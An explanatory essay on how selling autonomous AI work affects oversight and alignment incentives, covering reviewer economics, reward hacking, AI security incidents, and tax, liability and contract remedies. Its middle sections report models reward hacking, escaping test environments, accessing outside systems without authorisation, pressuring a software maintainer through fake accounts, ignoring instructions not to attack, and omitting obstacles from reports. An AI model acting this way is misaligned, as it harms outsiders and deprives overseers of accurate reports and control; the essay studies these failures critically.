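Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI and that they were free to overrule. When the suggestion was right, even the least experienced group classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, that group got about 20% right and the most experienced group about 45%.

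Checking also becomes less effective as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for tools in images like baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. If reviewers of AI work behave similarly, those who check all 1,000 cases from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time would catch 84 of the 100 errors. If the agent were wrong 1% of the time, they would catch seven of ten. Fewer errors would get through, three instead of 16, but at $2 per check, the cost of each error caught would rise from $24 to $286.

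That is a legitimate reason to reduce review as an agent improves, and it applies however the vendor charges. It also makes habitual approval hard to recognise, because a reviewer who rejects almost nothing might be inattentive or have a very good agent. An employer can find out which by planting known errors in the review queue. If the reviewer catches all 20 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably at least 86%, assuming the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

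### Utah's acne prescriptions

A Utah pilot that began on October 5, 2026, loosens human review in stages. In the pilot, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

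Suppose a physician paid $150 an hour takes five minutes for each check, which costs $12.50, and the weekly sample is 20 prescriptions. Review costs $1,250 for the first 100 patients and $5,000 for the next 400. The cost per patient is the same in both stages, but in the second, patients don't have to wait for approval, and a physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before they receive it. After the 500th patient, review costs $250 a week however many people Nolla treats, or $2.50 per patient at 100 patients a week and about 13 cents at 2,000. If each stage depends only on patient numbers, Nolla also has a reason to enrol the first 500 quickly.

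The table gives the chance that each stage reveals at least one error, if the physician recognises every error she sees.

| True error rate | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 98% | Over 99% | 56% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 2% |

The first 500 reviews will therefore probably reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If she finds none in 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. A physician who approves by habit makes the results look better than they are. At a 1% error rate, a physician who recognises every error has a 63% chance of finding at least one in the first 100 cases, but only a 39% chance if she recognises half of them.

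The weekly sample is better at tracking performance over months than at catching a sudden change. If a software update raises the error rate from 1% to 4% when Nolla is treating 500 patients a week, 20 patients a week will get a wrong prescription, but the sample has a 44% chance of including none of them. Even one error in the sample would be weak evidence of a change, because the old error rate would sometimes produce one too.

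The physician would miss some mistakes no matter how many cases she reviewed. If she sees only the photographs and answers the AI collected, she may not learn of an allergy it didn't ask about. A sample of prescriptions also leaves out patients the AI wrongly turned away, and a review in the first week can't show whether the treatment worked.

The short list of treatments probably protects patients more than the review schedule does. If a $12.50 check lowers the error rate by three percentage points, as in the earlier example, checking every prescription is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $417. Most wrongly prescribed acne creams probably cost less than that in harm. But isotretinoin, an acne drug taken as a pill, can cause severe birth defects. If the AI could prescribe it, a weekly sample of 20 would be very hard to defend.

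## How does selling autonomous work affect alignment priorities?

Selling autonomous work gives AI developers a commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice, but much less reason to fix faults that are rare, slow to appear or harmful to people other than the customer. Evidence from 2026 supports both points. Anthropic paused product development and some training to make its systems safer, yet several of its models' worst failures came to light only because an outside body was watching or a rival had disclosed a failure of its own. Nearly all of these failures happened in tests or internal use, so they can't show whether one way of charging is safer than another.

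### From Google Maps to coding agents

The idea of deliberately building AI as a tool predates today's AI products. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell complained that the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would choose the route the same way and then drive. Karnofsky thought programmers could set most software to run in either mode, and that a very capable AI in tool mode would be extremely useful and far safer.

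The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. The first was commercial, since people want to reach their destination and directions are only a means to that. A person who approves each step also limits the speed of the work. If human decisions take up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the whole process. The second reason was that an AI that chooses what data to examine, how long to think and which experiments to run will learn more than one that only answers questions. Gwern acknowledged that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the change, but expected the pressure toward agents to continue.

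The commercial forecast has held up well. Five rival coding tools became agents within about eight months of each other. Anthropic's agents spend 80% of session time waiting for a person, so by Gwern's reasoning, removing the waits would let them finish the same work five times as fast. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says the whole industry is moving toward agents because they make business sense and users want them. But people have stayed involved for longer than Gwern's argument might suggest. Anthropic saw signs of human involvement in 73% of the agent actions it sampled.

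His argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text, which is closer to Karnofsky's tool than to an agent. Developers then made the models good at acting through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Karnofsky was right that one system could run as a tool or as an agent, but that makes his proposal harder to enforce.

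Gwern's commercial argument didn't rely on wages. Two of his main examples were high-frequency trading and military drones, where buyers care more about speed than about labor costs.

### Faults that customers pay to fix

Autonomy makes a reliable model more valuable, which gives a developer money and a motive for alignment work. Suppose a customer gives an agent a million tasks a year, and each error costs $50. Reducing the error rate from 4% to 3% saves the customer $500,000. If a reviewer had been catching three quarters of the errors, the same improvement would save only $125,000. The improvement is therefore worth four times as much to the customer without the reviewer, and the developer can charge for some of that value even when the customer bears the cost of errors under the contract.

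Selling autonomous work would benefit some alignment research, because an agent that cheats on a software test or reports that it has finished when it hasn't is both misaligned in the ordinary sense and a bad product.

The opposing argument is about faults that harm people other than the customer, who doesn't pay for the damage. Suppose that one task in 100,000 harms an outsider, at an average cost of $100,000. A million tasks a year would then cause $1 million of damage, twice what the improvement in reliability was worth. A customer that runs 1,000 tasks a month would see such an incident about once in eight years, so a developer could sell the agent for a long time before the fault affected its sales. The developer would also have a reason to release the agent as soon as the visible errors were rare enough, even if nobody had tested it properly for the others.

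### Anthropic's flawed practice tasks

The best evidence that commercial and safety interests overlap comes from training. A model sometimes earns its reward by cheating, for example by exploiting a badly written practice task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described several attempts to stop it. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair.

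To test what would happen without this work, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models went through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree. If cheating on coding tasks leads to behaviour like this, a developer that removes cheating to please its customers also reduces the risk of such behaviour, even though few customers are paying it to do so.

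The same account also supports the opposing argument. Anthropic needed the freeze because it was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. The company also found that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older access controls and monitoring.

### Failures nobody was billed for

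Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it shouldn't have done. Anthropic collected these from its tests and its staff's own use of Claude, and put them in four categories:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a restriction to reach protected or paid data
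- getting around limits on its own web-browsing tool

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one case this year, this kind of fault affected people who weren't Anthropic's customers. On July 18, a Claude model submitted a false tip in a Philadelphia homicide investigation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Philadelphia's police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip unacceptable.

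Rare failures also take a lot of searching to find. OpenAI's disclosure of an incident prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 test transcripts in July, and it found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. That is about one in 47,000, so someone who checked 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding a case. The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out some of the transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious, as it reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

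In all four incidents, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and an outside testing company had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. If Anthropic is right, most customers would never see the fault and would have no reason to pay to have it fixed.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a more serious case in July. It had run several models on a cybersecurity challenge, for a total of 122 runs, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten, out of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting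 incident* (2026). In the worst, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The institute says this did no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulated internet. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they let Mythos 5 continue, and in others they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. When asked, it usually answered, given about four pieces of evidence, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When left to continue, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with 16 pieces of evidence. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued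 the attack in three of 25 runs.

A customer who interviewed this model before buying it would therefore have been reassured. Buyers of autonomous agents are paying for long tasks, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's alignment training works less well for long, difficult tasks than for direct questions. They lacked the information about that training to confirm this.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a clearly stated target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it stopped before that point.

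| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
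| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because a model that stops when an attack looks difficult may go further once it is more capable. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a statement from the model that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise the exercise as an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. This weakens the optimistic argument, because customers can reward a developer only for improvements they can measure,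 and here even specialists couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the fault.

Both organisations reacted quickly. The institute strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its tests. Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models until testers agreed to stricter rules. For its own tests, it built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Embarrassment and concern about safety seem to have been enough to prompt these changes, without any threat from a paying customer.

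### Missing files and cheating rates

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported a fault much closer to ordinary office work. In two tests, its new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI released the models and added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

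This fault could easily persist when customers buy finished work. A customer may not notice that a report is based on four files instead of five, because it will look just as complete. OpenAI found the problem, published it and reduced it in its own product. But companies that build their own agents on the same model presumably have to discover it and write similar instructions themselves.

Independent testing can make hidden faults commercially important. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026, with public figures on how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Buyers can now compare these rates before signing a contract, which gives developers with high rates a new reason to reduce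 them. The tracker is too recent for any developer to have trained a new model in response.

The two Google models differ almost eightfold in how much they cheat, so a company's overall commitment to safety can't be the only explanation. Google's faster and cheaper models are called Flash, and a customer who chooses on price alone could end up with much more cheating. The tracker covers only what Gray Swan thought to test, and its 25 scenarios may become less informative if developers train their models to do well on them.

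### What the prospectus says about the cost of safety

Anthropic tells investors that profit isn't its only aim. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets the directors fund safety work that may never earn anything, but it doesn't require them to spend a minimum amount on it.

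Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the company's roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic says that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Outsiders would then bear much of the loss, because a company can't pay out more than its assets and insurance cover.

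Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these pages are weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Fortune, 2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti criticizes the filing for saying little about the risks to anyone other than investors, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, draws almost the opposite lesson from the same document. He thinks Anthropic is trying to look like a normal company and is playing down how much it would give up for safety. But he notes that it won't slow its development alone. It will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but treats its other proposals for pacing AI as steps the whole industry has to take. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed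 up its own research. Competition therefore seems to limit how much Anthropic will give up for safety, even if its charter permits more.

Anthropic's security effort in the spring gives some idea of the amounts involved. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. If each engineer cost $1 million a year and the work lasted three months, their time was worth about $38 million. That would be about 0.3% of the roughly $11.6 billion in second-quarter revenue that Mowshowitz's figures imply. Delaying the features probably cost more than the engineers' time. Some of the work also protected Anthropic's models from theft, and a company with no interest in alignment would pay for that too.

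### An interpretability team changes course

A move toward practical safety work isn't always a response to the market. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, would shift from trying to explain the networks fully toward safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months.

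Lindsey gave scientific reasons for the change. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text looks achievable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The announcement gives no evidence that investor pressure led to the 18-month limit, though Anthropic is about to sell shares. A safety team that expects much stronger models soon has its own reasons to want results quickly. Whatever the motive, the commercial effect may be the same, since better monitors would let Anthropic sell agents that need less human supervision. The limit also lowers the priority of research that might take five years but might catch faults the monitors miss.

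### Should developers stop short of full autonomy?

Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors, then at the AI company Hugging Face, take the most direct position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and they object most to systems that can write and run their own code without human-set limits. One of their examples is a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Mitchell and her co-authors would allow partially autonomous agents with a person in control.

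The main objection is that a person formally in control may have little actual control. Gwern made this point about tools, citing Stuart Armstrong's warning that an AI's summary of a plan could leave out its worst consequence or present it in the most attractive way. Reviewers who approve by habit would make the problem worse. A reviewer who sees only the agent's account has nothing to compare it with, unlike the officers in 1980, who could check one warning system against another.

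In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Researchers could use it to study diseases, for example, without giving it any means to act.

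But a good predictor is most of what an agent needs. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to succeed, have a simple program carry out the answer, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that another agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Vendors could then keep selling agents, so tools wouldn't have to compete with them directly.

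The guardrail would still cost money. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the guardrail blocks 90 of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. If a person checks every blocked action at $2 each, the checks cost about $20,000, or $224 for each harmful action stopped. That is cheap if a harmful action costs thousands of dollars, but a vendor whose customers don't bear those costs may decide to leave the guardrail out.

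*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) would leave autonomy legal but change what developers measure. It argues that the standard tests, which mostly score AI working alone, steer research toward replacing people. AI earns little credit on these tests for asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty, the sort of behaviour GPT-6.2 lacked when it didn't mention a missing file. The paper recommends testing people and AI as teams. It concedes that experiments with people are slow and expensive, so it proposes cheap solo tests for early screening, simulated users for development and real participants only for systems close to release.

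### Influence that depends on being needed

Jan Kulveit is also the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which identifies a danger that would remain even if developers solved the problems above. The paper observes that companies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, businesses need customers with wages to spend, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, those institutions lose a reason to care what people want. The paper compares them to states that can neglect their citizens because they live on oil revenue.

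This change could happen without a rogue AI or any single bad decision. A company that replaced its staff would outcompete one that didn't, and a government that drew its taxes from AI companies would start to listen to them more than to voters. Each loss of influence would make the next harder to resist, as in Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap. More reliable agents could speed this up, because customers would hand over more of their work. The optimistic argument about alignment funding fails completely here, because the product would do exactly what each buyer wanted and still be harmful in the aggregate.

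Critics reply that people with capable and loyal AI systems would have good reason to use them to protect their position. They could ask the systems for advice on keeping their influence, and vote to tax the owners of AI while their votes still counted. Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition to make this difficult, because a company or country that held back alone would fall behind. Both views are largely speculative. Call centre employment has fallen by about 5% since 2023, but a loss on that scale doesn't show that workers are losing political power.

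Wage-benchmarked pricing also plays only a small role in their argument. An agent sold by the token would weaken an employee's bargaining position as much as one sold for a share of her salary, and whichever was cheaper would probably weaken it faster.

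## What would change the incentive?

Vendors would check their agents' work more carefully if they had to pay for the damage it causes. Courts, legislators and customers can each make vendors pay without having to decide in advance whether an assistant or an autonomous agent is the better product. Taxes would probably change less, because AI often costs a small fraction of the wage it replaces. A legal requirement for human review may not ensure that the reviewer finds any errors.

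Banning vendors from quoting wages would achieve little, because developers that bill by the token also profit from autonomy. The serious proposals would change how profitable autonomy is, what developers choose to build, or how much checking is done.

### Does the tax code favour software over staff?

Taxing labour more heavily than machines makes autonomy more profitable. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that American labour faced an effective tax rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. Software and equipment faced a rate of about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. The best rates in their model were 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Replacing the 2010s system with those rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4%, though welfare would rise by the equivalent of only 0.38% of consumption.

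Congress has since moved further from those rates with a 2025 act that lets companies deduct the full cost of software and equipment immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates the tax rate on corporate investments that only just break even, with a negative rate meaning a subsidy.

| Investment | Previous law, 2025 | Under the 2025 act |
|---|---|---|
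| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Staff skills specific to the company | 1.9% | 1.8% |

These figures come from a different model, so they don't extend the 2020 series exactly. The last row also shows that a company's investment in its own staff's skills gets the same rate as software.

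Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, denies that the tax code is biased toward machines. He argues that companies deduct wages in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct machines immediately treats the two equally. ITEP, a tax policy institute that favours higher taxes on large corporations, objects that a company can deduct a $500,000 machine at once but takes ten years to deduct the wages of a worker who earns $500,000 over that time. But the company also takes ten years to pay those wages. It deducts both costs when it pays them, so Michel is right on this point.

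His broader claim is less convincing. Workers still owe income and payroll tax on their wages, while a company that deducts the full cost of a machine pays almost no tax on it if the machine barely breaks even. This advantage matters most for so-so automation, which is by definition barely worth adopting. When AI is very profitable, companies still pay the 21% corporate rate on the profits.

Many AI customers, however, pay by the token or the resolved ticket instead of investing, and they deduct the fee as an ordinary expense, just as they would a wage. The main remaining tax difference is the employer's payroll tax, which is 7.65% of most wages, or about 77 cents on a $10 task. Michel adds that economists generally think workers bear this tax through lower pay, in which case abolishing it would eventually save employers little. Fairness is a good argument for equal tax treatment, but 77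 cents wouldn't reverse the customer's incentive in the earlier example, where an unsupervised agent priced at $1.50 left the customer $6.50 better off.

### A tax on automation itself

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find that if a government could set its taxes on labour and capital correctly, it would have no need to discourage companies from adopting automation. If it can't, a separate tax on automation helps. With other taxes as they stood in the 2010s, the best rate was 10.15%, so a company would automate a task only if that cut its cost by more than 10.15%. Employment would rise by 1.14%. The economy would lose little productivity, because the tasks the tax kept from being automated would be ones that machines did only slightly more cheaply than people.

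Such a tax would stop the bookkeeping firm from buying software at $9.50 per invoice to replace $10 of labour, but it wouldn't stop a purchase at $2, or the purchase of Sierra's agent at a quarter of the human cost. A vendor that charged $9.50 for software that costs $1 to run could also drop its price below $9 and keep the customer. The tax would therefore limit how close to the wage vendors can price, but it would do little to reduce sales of autonomous agents. A rate high enough to reduce those sales substantially would also block a lot of useful automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only an automation tax corrects their layoff trap, but the right rate depends on the same contested assumptions as the trap.

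Automation is also hard to define for tax purposes. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks, "What counts as one robot?" and has the same doubt about tokens. Some legislators would tax tokens anyway, and one bill would spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Developers already count tokens for billing, though each divides text into tokens differently. The larger problem is that a token tax falls equally on an agent that replaces a worker and an assistant that explains its reasoning to one. It also makes automated checks more expensive, and those are the only checks most vendors have a reason to buy.

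In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) argue that any fixed AI tax is fragile, because a rate designed for a world in which AI replaces workers does serious damage if AI makes them more valuable, and vice versa. They propose equal treatment of labour and capital, plus a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would raise the rate when AI-related unemployment rose or real wages fell, and could lower it below zero when conditions improved. Legislators would not have to predict the effects of AI, but the body would still have to work out whether AI or an ordinary recession had caused a fall in wages.

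### Liability for harm to outsiders

Liability law can make a developer pay for errors whose costs now fall on other people. In the earlier example, one agent task in 100,000 harmed an outsider, at an average cost of $100,000. That is $1 of expected harm per task, slightly more than Fin's fee. A vendor that had to pay it would fix the fault or stop selling the agent for that work. But if injured people recovered damages in only one case in five, the vendor would expect to pay 20 cents per task and would reject a fix that cost 50 cents per task, even though it would prevent $1 of harm.

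The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Two other proposals in Congress are narrower. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would simplify lawsuits against AI developers by people who aren't their customers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability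 for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), so the bill's prospects are uncertain.

Two enacted laws partly change the incentive by making it harder for developers to avoid liability for harm their AI causes. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Someone who suffers harm has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers injuries to people and damage to their private property, but not a company's lost profits, so if a shop's AI support agent invents a discount and the shop honours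 it, the shop still bears the loss.

Liability could discourage developers from looking for faults. Anthropic found three of its security incidents by searching its own test transcripts, and then published them. Under strict liability, each discovery might become evidence in a lawsuit. Legislators could reduce damages for faults that a developer finds and reports promptly, though that would weaken the incentive to prevent them. Courts would also have to divide responsibility. For example, Mythos 5, which Anthropic trained, attacked a real software project after the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access and switched off some of its safety filters.

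### Contracts that reward a correct handover

Businesses that buy AI agents could correct some of the same incentives without waiting for legislation. In the earlier support case, a person's time costs $10, half of the customers who get a wrong answer don't reply, and each uncorrected error costs the business $50. The agent should therefore answer only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. The table shows what a vendor with Fin's $0.99 fee would earn on average from answering, before subtracting its computing costs, under current terms and if it also paid $2.50 for each wrong answer.

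| Chance the answer is right | Cheaper for the business | Vendor's income from answering now | With a $2.50 charge per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A person | $0.74 | −$0.51 |
| 60% | A person | $0.79 | −$0.21 |
| 80% | The agent | $0.89 | $0.39 |
| 90% | The agent | $0.94 | $0.69 |

The vendor now earns nothing from a handover, so it profits from answering in every row. With the charge, it would answer only when that also benefits the business. Paying the vendor 82 cents per handover would have the same effect, because that is more than it makes from answering in the first two rows and less than it makes in the last two.

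Paying for handovers would let a vendor with a poor agent hand over every case and collect 82 cents each time, so the business would have to audit handovers and pay only for the ones that were needed. Charging for wrong answers doesn't reward needless handovers, but someone has to find the wrong answers. If audits found only one in ten, the charge would have to be $25 for each one found. Both methods also depend on the agent's ability to estimate how likely it is to be right.

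A $2.50 charge is enough to correct the decision to hand over, but it is far below the $30 average loss from a wrong answer in this case. Making the vendor bear the full loss would also affect how much checking it buys. In the $10 example, that vendor would buy the $2 human check when errors cost $200 and skip it when they cost $50, which is also best for the customer in both cases.

The vendor would pass its expected losses on to customers. If each error cost $200, it would have to add $8 to the price of an unsupervised agent, but only $4 to the price of a reviewed one, including the cost of the reviewer. A customer comparing the two quotes would see a risk that payroll savings now hide. But deciding who caused an error would be difficult. If the business gave the agent an out-of-date refund policy, the vendor shouldn't have to pay for the wrong answers that followed, and a contract with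 many such exceptions could produce more disputes than compensation.

### A reviewer required by law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

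Under the original Act, most of these rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 wouldn't apply to most customer service agents, because answering questions about refunds isn't a high-risk use.

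Limiting the requirement to high-risk uses makes economic sense. In the $10 example, compulsory review would waste 50 cents per task if each error cost $50, but would save $4 if each cost $200. The requirement also protects people such as rejected job applicants, who have no contract with the vendor and can't demand better terms.

But a vendor can meet a requirement for oversight with a reviewer who approves nearly everything. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, but awareness may not be enough. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 paper by Bastani and Cachon, which found that motivating people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI gets more reliable. Suppose that examining a case carefully costs a reviewer $2 worth of effort, and her employer pays her for each error she finds. The bonus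 has to be at least $50 if 4% of cases contain errors, and $2,000 if 0.1% do. At 50 cases a day, she would wait an average of 20 working days for each $2,000 bonus, and she might well stop examining cases carefully.

Planting known errors in 5% of cases would reduce the necessary bonus to $40, however rare real errors became. A law could require reviewers to catch a minimum share of these planted errors. Reviewers who approve cases out of habit would find this harder to satisfy than a rule that only requires someone to be present. The law would also let a vendor replace the reviewer with software that passed the same test, so it would protect the quality of checking but not the reviewer's job.

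### Government as the customer

Public purchasing influences what developers build by giving them a large customer that wants something other than a smaller payroll. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would start with health care and education, where governments already pay much of the bill. Public insurance covered $2.1 trillion of America's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023, and public money funds 92% of school spending. They propose that federal and state agencies set goals for AI that supports medical staff and teachers, then buy products that meet those goals. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, could also pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI's help.

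This last proposal creates demand for an assistant without specifying its design. A vendor could sell the assistant only by making nurse practitioners more capable, and would have no payroll savings to advertise. Doctors' associations would probably resist, as the American Medical Association has long resisted letting nurse practitioners do more on their own. The three economists therefore also want looser licensing rules.

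Governments have influenced technology in these fields before. About 10% of American hospitals had electronic health records before a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, and nearly all had them within a decade. But agencies can check whether a hospital has installed a records system much more easily than whether an AI tutor has made a teacher more effective. If they pay for higher test scores instead, vendors may neglect what the tests leave out, as in Holmström and Milgrom's example of teachers' pay.

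Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recognise that public money can protect weak products from competition. They suggest prize contests among several companies, most of which would fail, though they doubt that American politics would tolerate so many publicly funded failures. Agencies would also need staff who can tell a good product from a bad one, and the economists concede that government currently lacks this expertise.

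### Scoring people and AI together

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes to influence developers by changing the tests on which they compete. The new tests would evaluate people and AI as teams, and would also score what people learn, whether they rely on the AI when they should, and how easily the pair recovers from misunderstandings. A better score on today's tests doesn't guarantee a better partner. The paper cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI more accurate could make the team less useful, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

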